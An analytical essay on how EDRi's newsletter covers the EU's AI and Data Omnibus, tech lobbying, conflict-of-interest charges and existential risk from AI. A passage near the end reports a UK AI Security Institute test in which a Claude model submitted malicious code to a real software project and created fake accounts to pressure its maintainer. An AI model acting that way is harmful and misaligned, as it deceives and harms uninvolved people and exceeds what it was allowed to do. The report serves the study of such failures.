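The two new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

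EDRi's newsletters of 1 July and 16 July described the law only as weakening the Act and mentioned neither ban. Readers had to open the linked article to learn of the bans. There, EDRi called the harms "real and severe" but described the new rules as "headline bans" that "should not distract from the wider rollback".

EDRi's June paper gives its reasons for disliking the bans. The AI Act already has a yearly review for adding prohibitions, and EDRi thinks lawmakers should have used it and consulted the people affected, including sex workers. It fears that providers will block lawful adult content to be safe, and that they could be liable whenever somebody tricks a general-purpose system into producing prohibited output. The final wording partly addresses these fears, because a provider with adequate safeguards is not liable for every misuse. EDRi also argues that the ban on intimate images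 focuses on whether a person is identifiable when it should focus on consent. This is its weakest argument, because the ban applies only where the person has not given explicit consent.

The law also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect and fine these companies, and must publish its decisions. This could strengthen enforcement against large technology companies if the office gets enough staff, or merely make enforcement more remote from the people affected. EDRi has long asked for better enforcement, so it is odd that its June paper has no section on the subject.

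EDRi-gram does report good news at other times. The first article summarised in its 1 April issue was about a Council draft of the Data Omnibus that removed several of the most dangerous changes to data protection.

### "Simplification" or "deregulation"

The opening recitals of the AI Omnibus give the official reasons for it. Standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies and approve the bodies that test products. Applying the duties on time would therefore have cost companies more than lawmakers had expected. The recitals also cite competitiveness and innovation, and state that the changes do not reduce protection. The argument about timing is serious, because a person turned down by a hiring system gains little from a duty that no authority is there to enforce.

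EDRi argues that the EU should have sped up the guidance and funded the authorities instead of changing the dates. That would have been better in 2024. By the spring of 2026, with only a few months left, funding probably could not have produced the standards in time.

*The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), which EDRi published alongside the issue of 16 July, distinguishes real simplification from deregulation. It says that real simplification helps people use their rights, helps organisations understand their duties and supports regulators, while deregulation widens exceptions, weakens safeguards and leaves more to companies' discretion.

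By EDRi's own definition, the AI Omnibus contains both simplification and deregulation. A testing body can now make one application instead of several. An organisation assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of writing them again. Both changes are simplification, and EDRi accepts that the second can avoid duplication, though it fears that organisations will use it as a shortcut. The weaker duty on staff knowledge and the shorter public entry are deregulation, because they require less of companies and leave the public with less. The bans add new rules. The delay, which mattered most to industry, neither simplifies nor abolishes any rule, but for about 16 months it affects the public much as deregulation would.

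"Simplification" is therefore a poor name for the law as a whole. EDRi-gram regularly replaces the word with "deregulation", which is more accurate for the points it chose to report. In the February issue, EDRi also used "deregulation" to describe everything EU leaders had discussed at a summit on competitiveness, which stretches the term much further.

The data protection authorities took a position between the two. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply. Besides defending the registration, they wanted companies to stay responsible for their staff's knowledge of AI and were uneasy about the delay. Lawmakers followed them on the first point and partly on the second. Because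 they are public bodies and not campaigners, their opinion supports EDRi's case on registration better than another open letter would.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has the opposite complaint, that the changes were too cosmetic. She has a point too, because the Omnibus leaves the Act's articles on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight as they were. A company that found them unworkable in 2025 will mostly face the same text in December 2027. Her criticism is hard to reconcile with EDRi's view that the law is being weakened, but both can be partly right. The EU weakened some of the checks on companies without making the main duties much easier to carry out.

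### The Data Omnibus

The second half of the package has moved more slowly. On 1 July EDRi reported that governments had failed to agree on a text, and linked the failure to "serious questions" about pressure to weaken data protection. Two weeks later, its article on the summer break explained that Germany and Poland had led the blocking minority, and that some of the governments blocking the text wanted it to go further in industry's favour. Someone who had read only the first report might have supposed that they were defending privacy.

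The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed on a text on 21 October. The text would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without people's consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many providers already rely on this ground, but that its legality is disputed. The change would settle the dispute in their favour.

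The Council also decided to keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). EDRi had warned in July that a narrower definition could take some data outside the law altogether. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said that the deal maintained "high standards for data privacy". EDRi replied in *EU governments call it 'simplification'* (2026) that the deal "considerably weakens our rights", and asked Parliament to reject the weaker safeguards for AI and for pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes).

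noyb's *AI* (2026) went further than EDRi did. The group, an EDRi member, accused governments of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans and wrote that they had "passed" a change to the GDPR. They had agreed only on what to ask for in the negotiations. Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the trilogue comes after that. This time, readers who want to write to their representatives still can.

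## What it says about industry claims and existential risk

The newsletter's coverage of the AI industry is usually about money and access to lawmakers. Much less of it is about what AI systems can do, and almost none is about whether they could one day escape human control.

### The €73 million lobbying budget

In the issue of 1 July 2026, EDRi reported that the tech industry has an annual EU lobbying budget of €73 million, almost 60% more than in 2020. The figure comes from *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report that the German watchdog LobbyControl wrote with Corporate Europe Observatory, a similar group in Brussels. The two groups added up the lobbying spending that companies had declared in the EU's transparency register.

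The €73 million total covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million, as of 11 May 2026. Companies declare their spending as a range, and the two groups used the lower end. They left out lobbying consultancies and law firms to avoid counting the same money twice. If the declarations are accurate, the total is therefore a minimum for the biggest spenders. In October 2025 the same groups put spending by the entire digital industry at €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The newer figure is lower because it covers fewer organisations, not because spending halved.

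The register is voluntary, and its managers cannot fine anyone for a false entry. LobbyControl and its partner suspect that many companies declare too little. But after they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the corrections added €2.45 million to declared spending and removed about €45 million. For the 2026 report they dropped 16 of 189 entries, across all industries, because the amounts looked implausibly high. The increase since 2020 is also not adjusted for inflation.

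EDRi repeated, almost word for word, the two groups' statement that the money is "used to oppose strong rules to protect our digital rights". Some of it certainly is, but the totals cannot show how much, because the same lobbyists may also work on trade, tax or building permits for data centres.

Still, the imbalance is real. Meta alone declares at least €10 million in lobbying spending, about four times EDRi's entire 2025 income. While preparing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops whose 138 participants included 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations, by the two watchdogs' count. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the watchdogs have claimed that the package is largely the result of tech lobbying, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations were invited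 to respond. A proposal that matches a company's wishes does not prove that the company obtained it. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, requested by the Commission, had already singled out data protection and the AI Act, and Meta complained that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

In November 2025 EDRi recommended a podcast called "There are now more Big Tech lobbyists than MEPs". Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives the number behind such comparisons as 890 full-time lobbyists, against 720 members of the European Parliament. That number appears to cover everyone who lobbies on tech policy for the industry, whereas "Big Tech" usually means a few very large American companies.

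### Two charges of conflict of interest

In February 2026 EDRi complained that "a former Meta lobbyist" had become rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus in Parliament's industry committee, and called this "good old conflict of interest". A rapporteur drafts the committee's position and leads the talks on it. EDRi did not name the rapporteur, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party group. She ran Meta's EU lobbying from May 2020 to April 2023 and entered Parliament in 2024.

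EDRi described Salla's career correctly but was vague about her job. The complaint comes straight after a paragraph on Article 49(2) of the AI Act, so a reader would naturally assume that she was in charge of that change. Salla's *Declaration on Awareness of Conflicts of Interest* (2026) lists the laws in her file. These include the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules but not the AI Act, so her file is the Data Omnibus.

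Seven watchdog groups, not including EDRi, asked the committee to replace Salla. Their letter, which Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) published for Transparency International EU in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, gives more detail than the newsletter. Salla had lobbied on the privacy rules she would now help to rewrite, and as a member of Parliament she had met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025. The groups also wrote that she should have declared her old job as a potential conflict of interest.

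Salla denied bias and said that she had filed her declarations correctly, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, she said that she wanted rules that were "clear, workable" and continued to protect people's rights. Yvan Verougstraete, a vice-chair of the committee from a different political group, told the same newspaper that the appointment raised legitimate questions, but that inside knowledge of the platforms' strategies could be an asset. The watchdogs' letter documents a past job and later meetings, but no present financial stake in Meta. This history gives other members good reason to check her drafts closely, but it is weaker support for EDRi's unqualified verdict.

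EDRi made the second charge in half a sentence of its 1 July issue, writing that the EU's new AI envoy "is a tech CEO – conflict of interest in plain sight". The envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which oversees the company's managers; he is not its chief executive. His task is to advise the Commission on getting industry to use AI. The post is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

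The substance of this charge is much stronger. Siemens had lobbied to take AI in regulated products out of the AI Act. Snabe also has current interests in the industry he advises on. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), from four watchdog groups, again without EDRi, added that he owned shares worth over $4 million in C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings in Nvidia and Amazon.

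The Commission replied that the envoy's role at Siemens was not a conflict. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), it said that he would suspend his seats on the advisory boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud, and that it had safeguards in place. Suspending those seats would not affect any shares he holds. Bertuzzi quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the envoy was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. Forty-one members of Parliament asked what the safeguards were.

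The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, then opened an inquiry, Gonçalves reported in September in *Da administração da Siemens para Bruxelas* (2026). Four civil-society organisations had made the complaint, according to the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The Ombudsman can criticise an appointment but cannot cancel it, and Snabe was still speaking as envoy at the end of November, in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). He could not have used the post to get AI in machinery moved out of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because negotiators agreed to that change on 7 May, about a month before the Commission confirmed his appointment.

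### Little about extinction

Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies and some of the field's best-known scientists have publicly warned of it. The EDRi-gram issues of 27 November 2025 and of 18 February, 1 April and 1 July 2026 don't mention extinction, loss of control or superintelligence, though EDRi may have argued the point elsewhere.

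EDRi's recommendations show its scepticism about the AI industry. In April 2026 it suggested an episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock plans to put data centres in space. In February it recommended *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report by environmental groups that examined 154 claims that AI will help to solve the climate crisis and found 74% of them unproven. The same issue pointed to a talk on which companies and states control AI. These recommendations concern AI's drawbacks, ownership and exaggerated benefits, and a reader could agree with all of them and still worry about extinction.

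The silence on existential risk probably follows from EDRi's method. A campaign based on the Charter needs a person whose rights have been infringed and an authority to complain to, and a future catastrophe has neither.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigned alongside EDRi over facial recognition in Hungary, does take a position, but its papers on this subject represent only its own views. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) as the sole focus of policy. They object to treating such systems as inevitable, because this presents a political choice as a forecast. They also object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Multiplying even a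 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any present injustice, although the 1% is only an estimate.

This is a fair criticism of calculations that include trillions of future people. It weakens the basic worry less, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1% would be a judgement rather than a measured frequency, but governments rely on such judgements when they prepare for wars and pandemics. Loi and colleagues are more persuasive when they describe a different route to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against large dangers. On that view, EDRi's ordinary work would help protect against catastrophe.

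### The distraction argument

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further in AlgorithmWatch's newsletter. He writes that tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on the harm they did, while AI companies draw attention to harm that has not happened yet. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Politicians, journalists and the public can attend to only so many problems with AI.
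2. Warnings about extinction draw their attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination.
3. AI companies gain, because lawmakers then leave their current products alone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses a more detailed version and finds it "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the team is not disinterested.

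Attention is limited in a committee's timetable or a two-page newsletter, but it is less clearly fixed for AI policy as a whole, since interest in every side of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a warning about a very large danger can make people examine smaller ones more closely. They concede that some choices compete. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

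Their evidence on whether attention has moved is mostly American. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or rose, and foundations continued to fund groups that work on present harms. All this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and search figures are a better measure of curiosity than of how lawmakers spend their time.

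Events in Europe also give the argument little support. The risk of extinction from AI was in the news throughout the final negotiations on the AI Act, yet the final list of banned practices was twice as long as the one in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers also did not cite existential risk when they postponed protections in the AI Omnibus. EDRi's own newsletters blame that delay on the push for competitiveness.

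Whether companies gain is harder to settle. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 but did not pause. That September, von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He admits that a secret plan is unlikely, and suggests that executives saw the power of the story and used it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. The AI Act partly supports their argument, because the final law put duties on the makers of general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed in 2021.

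Companies may gain more from optimism. The Commission has written that new models are expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and it plans to help triple Europe's data-centre capacity. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) describes a letter from more than 200 scholars who asked von der Leyen to retract such claims about AGI, and notes that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Here, talk of very powerful AI leads directly to public spending, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. This is much closer to what EDRi-gram complains about.

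### Whether "hype" still fits

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, and few considered who owns the infrastructure that AI needs. The review is a useful warning about the academic literature, but it left out the technical reports and online essays where much of this debate takes place. Its search for papers also ended in September 2024, before AI agents that work for long periods without supervision came into wide use.

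The UK AI Security Institute has since described a case that fits neither "distant scenario" nor "hype". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) covers a test that the institute ran in July with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the original test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. One test incident is not evidence of impending human extinction, but it does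 show an AI system using deception against an unrelated person, which is the kind of behaviour that warnings about loss of control describe.

"Hype" is now a badly outdated description of what AI can do. In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. The word still fits many claims about what AI will do for the climate or the economy, which are the claims EDRi's recommendations mostly attack. But readers who judge the technology by the newsletter's tone will underestimate it. Stronger systems also make EDRi's concerns about surveillance and corporate power more pressing.

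### The code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover both sets of concerns. Companies that make the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include serious effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Bareis and colleagues note with some concern that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about existential risk, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

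A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it has more discretion over which of these to pursue. Early drafts put large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and civil-society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final text's requirement to look for other risks only partly addresses their objection.

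This is better evidence for the distraction argument than the evidence about internet searches, because loss of control stayed on a short mandatory list while discrimination came off it. It still doesn't show that loss of control pushed discrimination off, since the drafters could have kept both by listing five risks. Industry pressure is another possible explanation. Tech companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, and the code was often on the agenda, according to Digital Watch.

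There is also a reasonable case for the shorter list. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is in the model itself, whatever product contains it, while discrimination usually depends on how somebody uses the model. The AI Act's high-risk rules are the obvious way to deal with a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects women. This division made more sense before the AI Omnibus postponed those rules. A company that signed the code must already check whether its model could escape human control, but the maker of a hiring tool built on that model does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on biased data.
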